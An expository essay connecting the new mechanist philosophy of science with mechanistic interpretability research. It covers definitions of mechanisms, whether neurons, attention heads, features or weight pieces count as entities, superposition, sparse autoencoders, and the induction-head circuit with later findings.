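# Mechanisms in neural networks: the new mechanist philosophy of science and interpretability research

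## What philosophers mean by a mechanism, and how a transformer is built

The new mechanist philosophy is a movement in the philosophy of science whose members hold that many sciences, especially biology, explain a phenomenon by showing which organized parts and activities are responsible for it. It took shape in the 1990s and early 2000s, mostly among philosophers with ties to the University of Chicago and the University of Pittsburgh. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger branch of artificial intelligence research whose practitioners analyze trained neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs. They also call what they are looking for mechanisms. Such work is needed because engineers specify a training procedure that sets the numbers inside a network, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will do together.

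### The view the new mechanists rejected

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science took an explanation to be a kind of argument. According to the covering-law, or deductive-nomological, model, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein recounts the counterexamples that weakened support for this view. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, even though one can deduce the height from it. It is true that men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant, and one can deduce from this that a particular man who takes them will not, but the pills are not the reason. Someone who explains why opium put a patient to sleep by citing the rule that opium puts people to sleep has only described the effect again.

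The new mechanists added an objection based on the practice of biology. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) discuss cellular respiration, in which cells harvest energy from food and store it in molecules of ATP. One could state as a law that, in the last phase, the ratio of oxygen molecules used to ATP molecules produced is at most 1:3. This law would cover many cases, but a biologist would still wonder why the ratio holds. It holds because the main process of ATP formation occurs three times within the sequence of reactions that ends in water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that combined "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that combined "law" with it. The count shows that biologists think their explanations lie in mechanisms, but it is weak evidence about what explanation is, since scientists may use the word loosely.

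### Three definitions of a mechanism

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most cited definitions: mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes ...". Entities are the things that act, such as a neurotransmitter molecule or a stretch of DNA. Activities are what entities do to produce change, and verbs such as "bind", "diffuse" and "unwind" usually name them. Machamer and colleagues call their view dualist because they refuse to reduce either to the other. They know of no activity in neurobiology or molecular biology that occurs without an entity, and entities produce change only through activities. Organization includes the location, structure and orientation of the entities and the order, rate and duration of the activities. For instance, two neurons must be close together for a transmitter to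 diffuse from one to the other.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by virtue of its component parts, its component operations and their organization. They add that its "orchestrated functioning" is responsible for one or more phenomena. In their example, the heart pumps blood because its chambers contract and relax and its valves stop blood from flowing back, all with precise timing.

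Stuart Glennan published arguably the earliest of these definitions in 1996. In his 2017 book *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, he offered a deliberately minimal one that he hoped would capture their common ground. On this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities or parts "whose activities and interactions ..." so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that philosophers have broadly adopted this definition.

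All three accounts link a mechanism to something it does, and require that it have parts, that the parts do things, and that their arrangement affect the result. Much of the remaining difference is vocabulary. Kaiser notes in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that entities are also called parts or component parts, and activities are also called interactions or operations. But some of these choices reflect a philosophical commitment. Glennan's 1996 definition referred to parts that interact according to direct causal laws. Machamer and colleagues objected that the fields they studied have few such laws, and that describing an interaction records a change in properties without explaining what caused it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen preferred "operation" because it draws attention to the part being acted on, as when an enzyme operates on a substrate. The minimal definition includes both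 activities and interactions and doesn't settle the dispute.

The definitions differ more substantially on regularity. Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Critics pointed to mechanisms that work irregularly or only once, and Glennan's minimal definition drops the requirement. It also omits the terms "start" and "finish". Bechtel and Abrahamsen had worried that these terms favour linear processes, whereas many biological mechanisms respond continuously to the larger systems around them. Glennan's definition leaves out function too, because some mechanisms serve no purpose.

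The minimal definition is broad and does not say how separable the parts must be. In 1996, Glennan had required that one could in principle take a part out and study its properties in another context. The philosopher James Woodward's 2002 definition required that the generalizations governing each component be independently changeable. Hochstein describes the worry that if the definition is too loose, everything is a mechanism, and calling something a mechanism explains nothing. A neural network would meet the minimal definition rather easily, since it has parts, the parts do things, and their arrangement affects the output, but it might fail the stronger requirements about separable parts.

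### Craver's diagram

Carl Craver's 2007 diagram has become the standard picture of a mechanism. A system S is at the top, engaged in some behaviour ψ (psi), and the phenomenon is "S's ψ-ing". The parts, X₁, X₂ and so on, are below it, each engaged in its own activity, so X₁ is φ₁-ing (phi) and X₂ is φ₂-ing. Arrows connect the parts. Dotted lines from S to the parts show that the parts and their activities lie within the system and its behaviour.

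A nerve cell's firing, which Machamer and colleagues describe in detail, fits the scheme. Let S be the axon terminal, the end of the fibre along which the cell sends its signal. Its ψ-ing is depolarizing, which means that the voltage inside rises from a resting level about 70 millivolts below that of the fluid outside to a peak about 50 millivolts above it. The parts include a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein that sits in each sodium channel and carries positive charges. Depolarization spreading down the fibre repels those charges, and the corkscrew rotates and opens a pore through the membrane. The protein bends, and hairpin turns in it move into the pore, where their charges make the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow into the cell and raise the voltage. X₁ is the corkscrew and its φ-ing is rotating, X₂ is the hairpin and its φ-ing is moving into the pore, and X₃ is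 the sodium and its φ-ing is flowing inwards.

The arrows between the parts represent causation, as when the corkscrew's rotation opens the pore. The dotted lines represent composition. The rotation is part of the terminal's depolarization, not an outside event that causes it. Depolarization is in turn a component of the mechanism by which one neuron signals to another, and that mechanism is part of larger ones in the brain.

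An alternative diagram shows the mechanism horizontally, as a process between inputs and outputs. In this version, S turns the inputs into the outputs, and the components are whatever mediates between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two diagrams as interchangeable, but notes that the horizontal one allows for entities that are not clearly localized or spatially isolated from each other. The horizontal diagram suits neural networks better because their parts have positions in a computation, and their physical location is incidental.

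### Inside a transformer

Most networks that interpretability researchers now study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of d numbers, where d is fixed and may be in the thousands.

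From there on the model keeps one running vector at each token position. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each of which has an attention module, made up of several attention heads, and a block known as a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe a layer as two additions. If h is the stream on entering the layer, h′ the stream halfway through and h″ the stream on leaving, then, apart from a rescaling step that they omit for simplicity:

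h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each head and MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back without overwriting anything. The final stream is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all the heads and blocks. This is a large part of why transformers are well suited to analysis by parts, since a researcher can pick out one term in the sum and ask what difference it makes.

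Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. To calculate its output at one position, the head multiplies that position's query by the key at each position it can draw on, divides the resulting scores by a constant, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. It then averages the values at those positions using these weights and maps the result back to length d. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the text "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might put nearly all its weight on "France", bringing information about the country to the position where the model predicts the next word.

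An MLP block works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. W₁ usually expands the vector to several times its length before W₂ shrinks it again, and the entries of the expanded vector are the block's neurons. According to the survey, MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge, while heads mainly route information. This division is a rough tendency that the architecture does not guarantee.

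After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at each position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" has a logit 2 higher than "Rome", the model gives it about 7.4 (e²) times the probability. Researchers often use such a difference to measure a behaviour.

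The matrices and constants in all these steps are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, including the residual stream, the attention pattern of a head, and the values of the neurons. A claim about what a head does on one sentence is a claim about activations, so it may not hold for another sentence even though the weights are the same.

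### Features, circuits and interventions

Heads, neurons and MLP blocks are units, which are parts of the architecture whether or not they matter to a given behaviour. Interpretability researchers would like units with a clear meaning, but single neurons often lack one because the same neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction in the space of possible activations, that tracks some property of the input, such as the presence of the colour blue. That property is the feature's content. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the behaviour connected with its content.

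Researchers can draw a network's whole computation as a graph, with units or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that they propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP blocks that reproduces the behaviour across a dataset of prompts. Others trace how features combine to produce the output on a single prompt.

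Researchers test such proposals by intervening on activations. One method, ablation, removes a part's contribution. The experimenter runs the network, replaces the output of one attention head, for example, with zero or with its average over many texts, lets the later layers compute from the altered stream, and measures how much the logits change. Using zero may put the network in a state that no real text would produce, so some of the change may come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the head's contribution. Using the average usually disrupts the network less.

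Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, an experimenter might run the model on "The capital of Italy is", store the output of one head, then run the model on "The capital of France is" and replace that head's output with the stored one. If the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks from 4 to 1, that head makes a large difference to which capital the model names. The test doesn't show which heads handle what the two prompts have in common. A head that helps the model recognize that a city name should come next does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it would change little, though ablating it might ruin the answer.

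Interpretability researchers and the new mechanists use "mechanism" in similar ways. Barez and colleagues use it for the organization of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a behaviour, which is close to Glennan's minimal definition. Philosophers have begun to connect the two fields deliberately. Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, through their functional organization, and Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the new mechanists' concepts directly to deep networks. But a shared vocabulary doesn't show that networks can be explained the way biologists explained the sodium channel. Biologists could work out the channel because it has parts with stable properties and distinct jobs. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will develop such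 parts, and how far trained networks have them is a question for argument and experiment.

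## Which parts of a network count as entities

Researchers can divide a transformer's computation into neurons, attention heads, directions in activation space or pieces of weight matrices, and a part under one division can overlap several parts under another.

### What an entity has to be

Machamer and colleagues hold that scientists pick out an entity by its properties and its location in space and time, and that some of those properties determine what it can do. For example, a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor because of its shape and charge distribution. Kaiser adds that entities typically have a size, a shape and often a boundary such as a membrane, and that their properties are fairly stable. To belong to a mechanism, an entity must take part in an activity at least once while the mechanism runs. Its role may be passive, as when an ATP molecule binds to a calcium pump.

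Kaiser also warns against relying on natural boundaries. The mechanism of muscle contraction, for example, includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre's membrane and excludes many things inside it. Similarly, the box around an attention head in an architecture diagram may not mark the boundary of a mechanism. Kaiser takes entities to be material objects, and whether anything in a network qualifies depends on how its mathematics relates to the hardware. Setting that question aside, an address in the computation, such as head 3 of layer 5, can serve in place of a spatial location.

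These requirements don't yet separate real parts from useful fictions. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver uses the example of the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse. One can read the equations as describing "activation particles" that move within the membrane and change its conductance. The particles account for the features of the impulse, but no neuron contains them. Ion channels, by contrast, pass five tests. They have a stable cluster of properties, which researchers learned more about by sequencing the channels and working out their structure. Several independent techniques detect them. Experimenters can use them to change other things, such as the membrane voltage. They exist under normal conditions as well as in contrived experiments, and they affect the nerve impulse.

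The test of independent detection comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who calls it robustness. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), he counts a thing as robust if one can detect, measure, derive or produce it in several independent ways. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) gives his probabilistic argument for the criterion. If m methods fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that all fail is pᵐ. Three independent methods that are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time.

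The calculation fails if the methods share a source of error. Wimsatt's example is IQ tests. Agreement among them looked like evidence that they measured something real, but the designers of newer tests had chosen questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests. He also discusses the mesosome, which biologists once took for a bacterial organelle. It appeared under various preparation methods, but its size and number varied with the method in ways that made no sense for a cellular body. By the mid-1980s biologists had recipes for producing or avoiding mesosomes, which they now widely regard as artifacts.

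### Neurons

A neuron in an MLP block passes several of these tests easily. Its weights stay fixed after training, it has a fixed location in the network, and its output changes the residual stream. The block also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a neuron is more than an arbitrary axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because if every vector in it were rotated and the weights that read from it were adjusted to undo the rotation, the model would compute the same outputs even though every coordinate had changed. A single coordinate of the stream is therefore a poor candidate for an entity.

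Some neurons also have a clear function. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect simple visual properties such as curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features. Neuroscientists have found the same in brains, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field.

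Polysemanticity doesn't by itself stop a neuron from being an entity. Kaiser notes that ATPases, proteins that move ions across membranes, work in many different mechanisms. But an ATPase keeps its properties from one mechanism to another, so a biologist can say what it contributes without listing everything around it. Suppose a neuron responds to both French text and chemical formulas. Its value doesn't show which is present, and it pushes the stream in the same direction either way. Later layers can tell the two cases apart only by also using the values of other neurons. The neuron still acts, but an account of what it is doing on a given text has to include those other values.

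### Attention heads

A head has more internal structure than a neuron. In Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), researchers separated its computation into a query-key part, which determines where the head looks, and an output-value part, which determines what it copies. Let hᵢ be the stream at position i. The head's output at that position is

headᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V hⱼ

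where j runs over the positions the head can draw on. The weights Aᵢⱼ are

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(hᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K hⱼ / √k)

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the query, key and value, and W_O maps the result back to the residual stream. The dimension of the query vector is k, and softmax turns scores into weights. W_Q and W_K are used only to compute the weights, and W_V and W_O only to compute what the head copies. Before weighting, what the head copies from position j depends only on hⱼ.

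This separation leads to a characteristic error. Suppose a head helps a small model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". At both "in" and "at", the query-key part makes the head attend to "keep". The output-value part then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", because it has no access to the word the head is attending from. The head must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The researchers often found errors like this in one-layer models.

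An attention head's weights affect its output only through the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V. For example, multiplying W_V by an invertible matrix and cancelling the change in W_O would change the value vectors but not the head's output. The two products are therefore better candidates for entities than the individual queries, keys and values.

A head can be the wrong boundary for an entity, even though it looks like a natural unit because it adds its own term to the stream. The boundary is too wide if one head does unrelated jobs on different texts, and too narrow if several heads share a job. Suppose that a model has to move a vector v from "France" to "is". One head could supply 0.6v and another 0.4v, or they could split it in any other proportion, without affecting later layers, which receive only the sum. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that heads are polysemantic and that networks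 spread representations across heads and even across layers. They conclude that architectural units are not a natural way to divide a network.

### Features and superposition

Features are the main alternative to these units, but "feature" can mean either what a network represents or whatever in the network represents it, and only the second could be one of the network's entities. Philosophers of mind call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle, a distinction that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. For example, a direction in activation space may be a vehicle whose content is the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other, for instance by finding a direction that does affect the output but taking it to represent cats when it represents cat-shaped things.

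Elhage and colleagues define features mainly by content. In their preferred working definition, a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also leaves open what represents each property in a smaller network, which has too few neurons to dedicate one to each. They hypothesize that networks use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d.

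For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them the directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length 1 and they lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network represents a set of active features by adding their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

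| Active features | Activation vector | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network reads all three correctly. When two are active, they interfere and the network reads each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network reads all three as zero.

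Whether superposition helps a network depends on how often features occur together. If three features each appear independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of inputs, the figure is 57%. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent most of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a second condition, that the task must tolerate small errors. It suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference from other features.

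Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions and to recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. They also found triangles in their toy models.

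Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons. In the three-feature case, the first coordinate is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so it responds to all three. The architecture fixes the axes, while training determines the feature directions, and when there are more features than axes, they can't each have their own axis.

The experiments are weaker evidence about large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of their results would generalize to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of later work, reports that the geometry changes with the training objective and with correlations in the data. It also describes findings from trained language models that don't fit the picture of one direction per feature. Some quantities vary along curved surfaces, and some concepts take up several dimensions.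 The review leaves open how common these alternatives are.

### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

If features lie in superposition, neither the axes nor a standard method such as principal component analysis will reveal them, since such methods find no more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can find more. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. From an activation vector x it computes a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

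f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction, and the corresponding entry of f gives the strength at which it is present. In the simplest version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes activity, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_d have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the entries of f smaller.

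The three-feature case shows why the penalty helps. Suppose that one feature is active at a time, at strength 1. An autoencoder whose directions are w₁, w₂ and w₃ can rebuild every vector exactly with a single active entry, so the penalty is λ. One that uses the two axes and their opposites can also rebuild every vector exactly, but features 2 and 3 each need two active entries, 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty for each is about 1.37λ. Training therefore favours w₁, w₂ and w₃. The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers have to work out what each direction represents afterwards, often by looking at the texts that activate it.

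Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic drew wide attention to the method in 2023. They used it to decompose a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. By January 2025, according to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders and related methods were the most popular way of decomposing networks without labelled data, but they had serious limitations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The reconstruction errors were partly predictable from the activations, so they probably contained structure that the method had missed, not just noise.

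Sparsity can also produce odd results. An autoencoder may learn one direction for words beginning with "e" and another for "elephant". It can then reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the "e" direction inactive on "elephant", so that direction comes to represent words that begin with "e", except "elephant". Researchers in 2026 have kept the method but expect less of it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accepts that some features are geometrically more complicated than a single direction, but holds that sparse coding can still find local structure among them.

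The directions only partly meet Wimsatt's criterion. The best evidence for a direction would be agreement between methods with different weaknesses. For example, a researcher might subtract the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another, train a classifier to detect the same property, and compare both results with a direction from an autoencoder. Agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same activations with the same penalty would be much weaker evidence, for the same reason as agreement between the IQ tests. The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good directions for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat data have them. The number of directions and how specific they are also depend on the autoencoder's size, an effect researchers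 call feature splitting. This dependence on the method raises the worry that the directions may be artifacts, as the mesosome was, although an autoencoder that never sees refusals would not be expected to find a direction for them.

### Is a direction a part or a property?

Even a robust direction might not be an entity. Wimsatt applies his criterion to properties as well as objects, and the philosopher Khalili argues that independent detection supports the reality of particular instances of properties.

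There is a good case that a direction is only a property of the activation vector. A wind from the south-west has a northward and an eastward component, but it does not consist of two smaller winds, and other axes would describe it just as well. Every direction in activation space exists whether or not the network uses it, and the same direction can be present at many token positions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on objects lists as one proposed contrast that a property may have many locations while an object has only one. On this view the activation vector is the entity, and it affects later layers by virtue of properties such as having a large component along some direction. Features would not be parts, but they would still matter to the explanation, since Machamer and colleagues hold that entities act by virtue of their properties.

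The opposing view is that a vector added to a transformer's residual stream can count as an entity. Suppose a head in layer 5 adds the vector 2w at the seventh token. This contribution is a particular thing with a location and a source, and weights in layer 8 may respond to it and to little else in the stream. An experimenter can subtract it, or add it to the stream on another text and see whether it has the same effect. It therefore comes close to meeting Glennan's 1996 requirement that parts be separable from their mechanism. That requirement may be too strong, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some short-lived parts of biochemical mechanisms might fail it.

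Superposition weakens the case for treating features as parts. In the three-feature example, w₁ + w₂ is the same vector as −w₃, so the vector alone isn't enough to tell whether it consists of two features or a negative amount of the third. Excluding negative amounts still leaves more than one possible combination, because adding equal amounts of all three features doesn't change the vector. Removing one feature also changes the reading for another. If an experimenter removes w₂ from w₁ + w₂, the reading for feature 1 rises from 0.5 to 1.

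Researchers can use the rest of the network to settle whether a contribution to an activation vector counts as a part. If they can identify the unit that added the contribution and the weights that respond to it, they have a reason to count it as a part that doesn't depend on their choice of axes. If they have only fitted a set of directions to activations, it is safer to call each direction a property of the activation vector.

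### Pieces of weight matrices

We need to look at what writes and reads a direction, which suggests looking for entities in the weights. In a related criticism, Sharkey and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders decompose the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. Weights also meet the stability requirement better than activations do.

A whole weight matrix is usually too large to have a single job, but one can write it as a sum of simpler matrices. The simplest kind has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Given a stream vector h, it computes (v · h)u, which is u scaled by how much of v is present in h. Such a piece has fixed properties and a location in the network, and one can state what it does in a sentence. Parameter decomposition is the search for pieces like this, or for larger ones that span several matrices. But one can split a matrix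 into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a reason to prefer one split. One proposal is to look for pieces such that the network needs only a few of them on any given input.

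## What the parts do: activities and organization

An explanation of a network's behaviour has to state what the network's parts do and how their contributions fit together, as well as what the parts are. The new mechanists disagree about how to describe what parts do, and this affects what we should expect from an account of an attention head.

### Activities, interactions and operations

Machamer and colleagues treat activities as basic because they think talk of entities and properties leaves something out. Some philosophers hold that an activity is only the exercise of a capacity, such as aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches. Machamer and colleagues reply that nobody could identify this capacity without first identifying the activity, since we know that aspirin can relieve headaches only because we know that it does. They also argue that the word "cause" explains little until a more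 specific verb, such as "push", "carry" or "burn", replaces it.

The aspirin argument is about how we learn about capacities, and it doesn't show that activities exist in addition to them. Piccinini (2017), in *Activities are Manifestations of Causal Powers*, rejects the dualism of entities and activities. On his view, an activity occurs when an entity's causal power meets a suitable partner, so a mechanism needs only entities, their properties and their organization.

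Glennan speaks of interactions, in which a change in one part's properties causes a change in another's. Bechtel prefers the term "operations". Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that an operation typically has an active part, which starts or maintains it, and a passive part, which it changes. They also mention a partial synthesis by the philosopher Tabery, who treats activities and property changes as complementary.

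The synthesis suits neural networks. "Changing the token at position 3 changes the logits at position 5" describes an interaction, which an experimenter can test directly. "The head copies the token from position 3 to position 5" describes the activity that brings the change about. In Bechtel's terms, the head is the active part and the residual stream is the passive one. An explanation needs claims about interactions as evidence and claims about activities to make the process intelligible.

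Machamer and colleagues require mechanisms to have productive continuity, meaning that each stage produces the next without a gap. In a diagram of A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and a researcher who can't say which activity an arrow stands for has left a gap in the explanation. The first stage is the set-up, which includes the structure and arrangement of the entities as well as background conditions such as temperature. The last is the termination condition, an endpoint that researchers single out because, for example, it completes a process or yields a product. The amount of detail needed to show continuity depends on the field. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and don't explain chemical bonds by quantum mechanics.

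### The induction circuit

The induction circuit completes repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B. For example, this helps the model repeat an unfamiliar surname that the tokenizer has split into several pieces. Anthropic's researchers worked out the circuit in 2021 in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks.

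Take the text "A B C A", with a special start token in front. The set-up consists of the trained weights and a residual stream that holds a vector for each of these five tokens. The first entity to act is a previous-token head in layer 1. At every position it puts most of its weight on the position before, and copies information about the token there into the stream. If e(x) is the vector for token x and P is the product W_OW_V for this head, the stream at B's position becomes roughly

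h = e(B) + P e(A)

so it now holds a record that A came before B.

The second entity is the induction head in layer 2. At the final A, it compares its query with the keys at all five positions. Its score for position j contains the term

e(A)ᵀ W_QᵀW_K P e(xⱼ₋₁)

where xⱼ₋₁ is the token before position j. Training has produced matrices that make this term large when xⱼ₋₁ is also A. Suppose that the term is 5 at B's position and 0 at the other four, and that the rest of the score is negligible. The softmax then gives B's position e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the weight. The activity so far is matching. The head's output-value part then copies B into the stream at the final A, and the last matrix of the network turns this into a higher logit for B. That higher logit is the termination condition.

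The organization is as important as the two heads. Heads in the same layer read the same stream and can't use each other's output, so the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head, and a one-layer model can't contain this circuit. The previous-token head's record also has to be at B's position and enter the induction head's keys. When these conditions are met, each arrow stands for a specific activity. The first head copies, and the second matches and then copies.

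The researchers tested the account on random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow others don't help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. An induction head that finds no match attends to the start token and has almost no effect.

### What later work changed

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads also explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured this ability by how much smaller the prediction error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, they found that the ability and induction heads appeared together early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In small models without MLP blocks, ablations gave strong evidence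 that induction heads account for most of the ability. For large models, they rated their evidence for the same claim as medium and correlational.

Later evidence has weakened the broad claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on tasks illustrated by ten examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Some heads score highly on both measures, so they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as ablating random heads, whereas ablating function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, so the two studies were partly explaining different things.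 Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, which shows that a head's activity can change during training, even though its weights are stable afterward.

The account of copying has also become more complicated. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which attend to the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of the next multi-token word. Ablating concept heads made models worse at translating and producing synonyms, while ablating token heads made them worse at copying nonsense. With its top 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

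Matching is also a matter of degree. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied sequences in which the next token depends on the previous k tokens. They proved that a two-layer circuit with k copying heads in its first layer can compare the current context with every earlier one and weight each earlier context by how much it overlaps with the current one. If each matching token adds β to the score, an earlier context with m matching tokens gets a weight of eᵐᵝ.

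For example, suppose k is 2 and one earlier context matches on both tokens and was followed by X, while ten match on only one token and were followed by Y. Ignoring everything else, the circuit gives X a probability of about 85% if β is 4, but only 42% if β is 2. As β grows, the circuit approaches strict look-up. Trained transformers showed the attention patterns that the theory predicts, and partial matches help them when exact matches are rare. The 2021 account of the circuit was therefore a useful idealization, since the same two stages remain.

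*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that the circuit is simple at the level of weights. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. This is unusually good support for a claim about organization, but it concerns a model built to be easy to analyze.

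### Is matrix multiplication an activity?

Rabiza counts convolution, ReLU and softmax among the activities of an image classifier. The set-up is a network with its parameters and an image, and the termination condition is the softmax that produces a probability for each class. One could object that these operations are only our way of writing down a mapping from inputs to outputs.

Attention heads lend some support to this objection. Since a head's output depends on W_O and W_V only through their product, a program could multiply the two matrices in advance and never form the value vectors. Anthropic's researchers note that this would be very inefficient, but the output would be the same. Forming value vectors is therefore an activity in only one way of running the network. Information moves from B's position to the final A either way, so moving it is more plausibly an activity of the network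 itself.

Another difficulty is that "multiplies matrices" is true of every head. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a statement that a model only multiplies matrices or predicts tokens settles how it is causally organized. A complete formula for the network would be accurate, but on its own it wouldn't explain why the network behaves as it does in a given context. Like "causes" in Machamer and colleagues' argument, "multiplies" is too general and needs a more specific verb. We can reasonably regard matrix multiplication as the lowest level that interpretability researchers analyze, and matching and copying as the activities it carries out.

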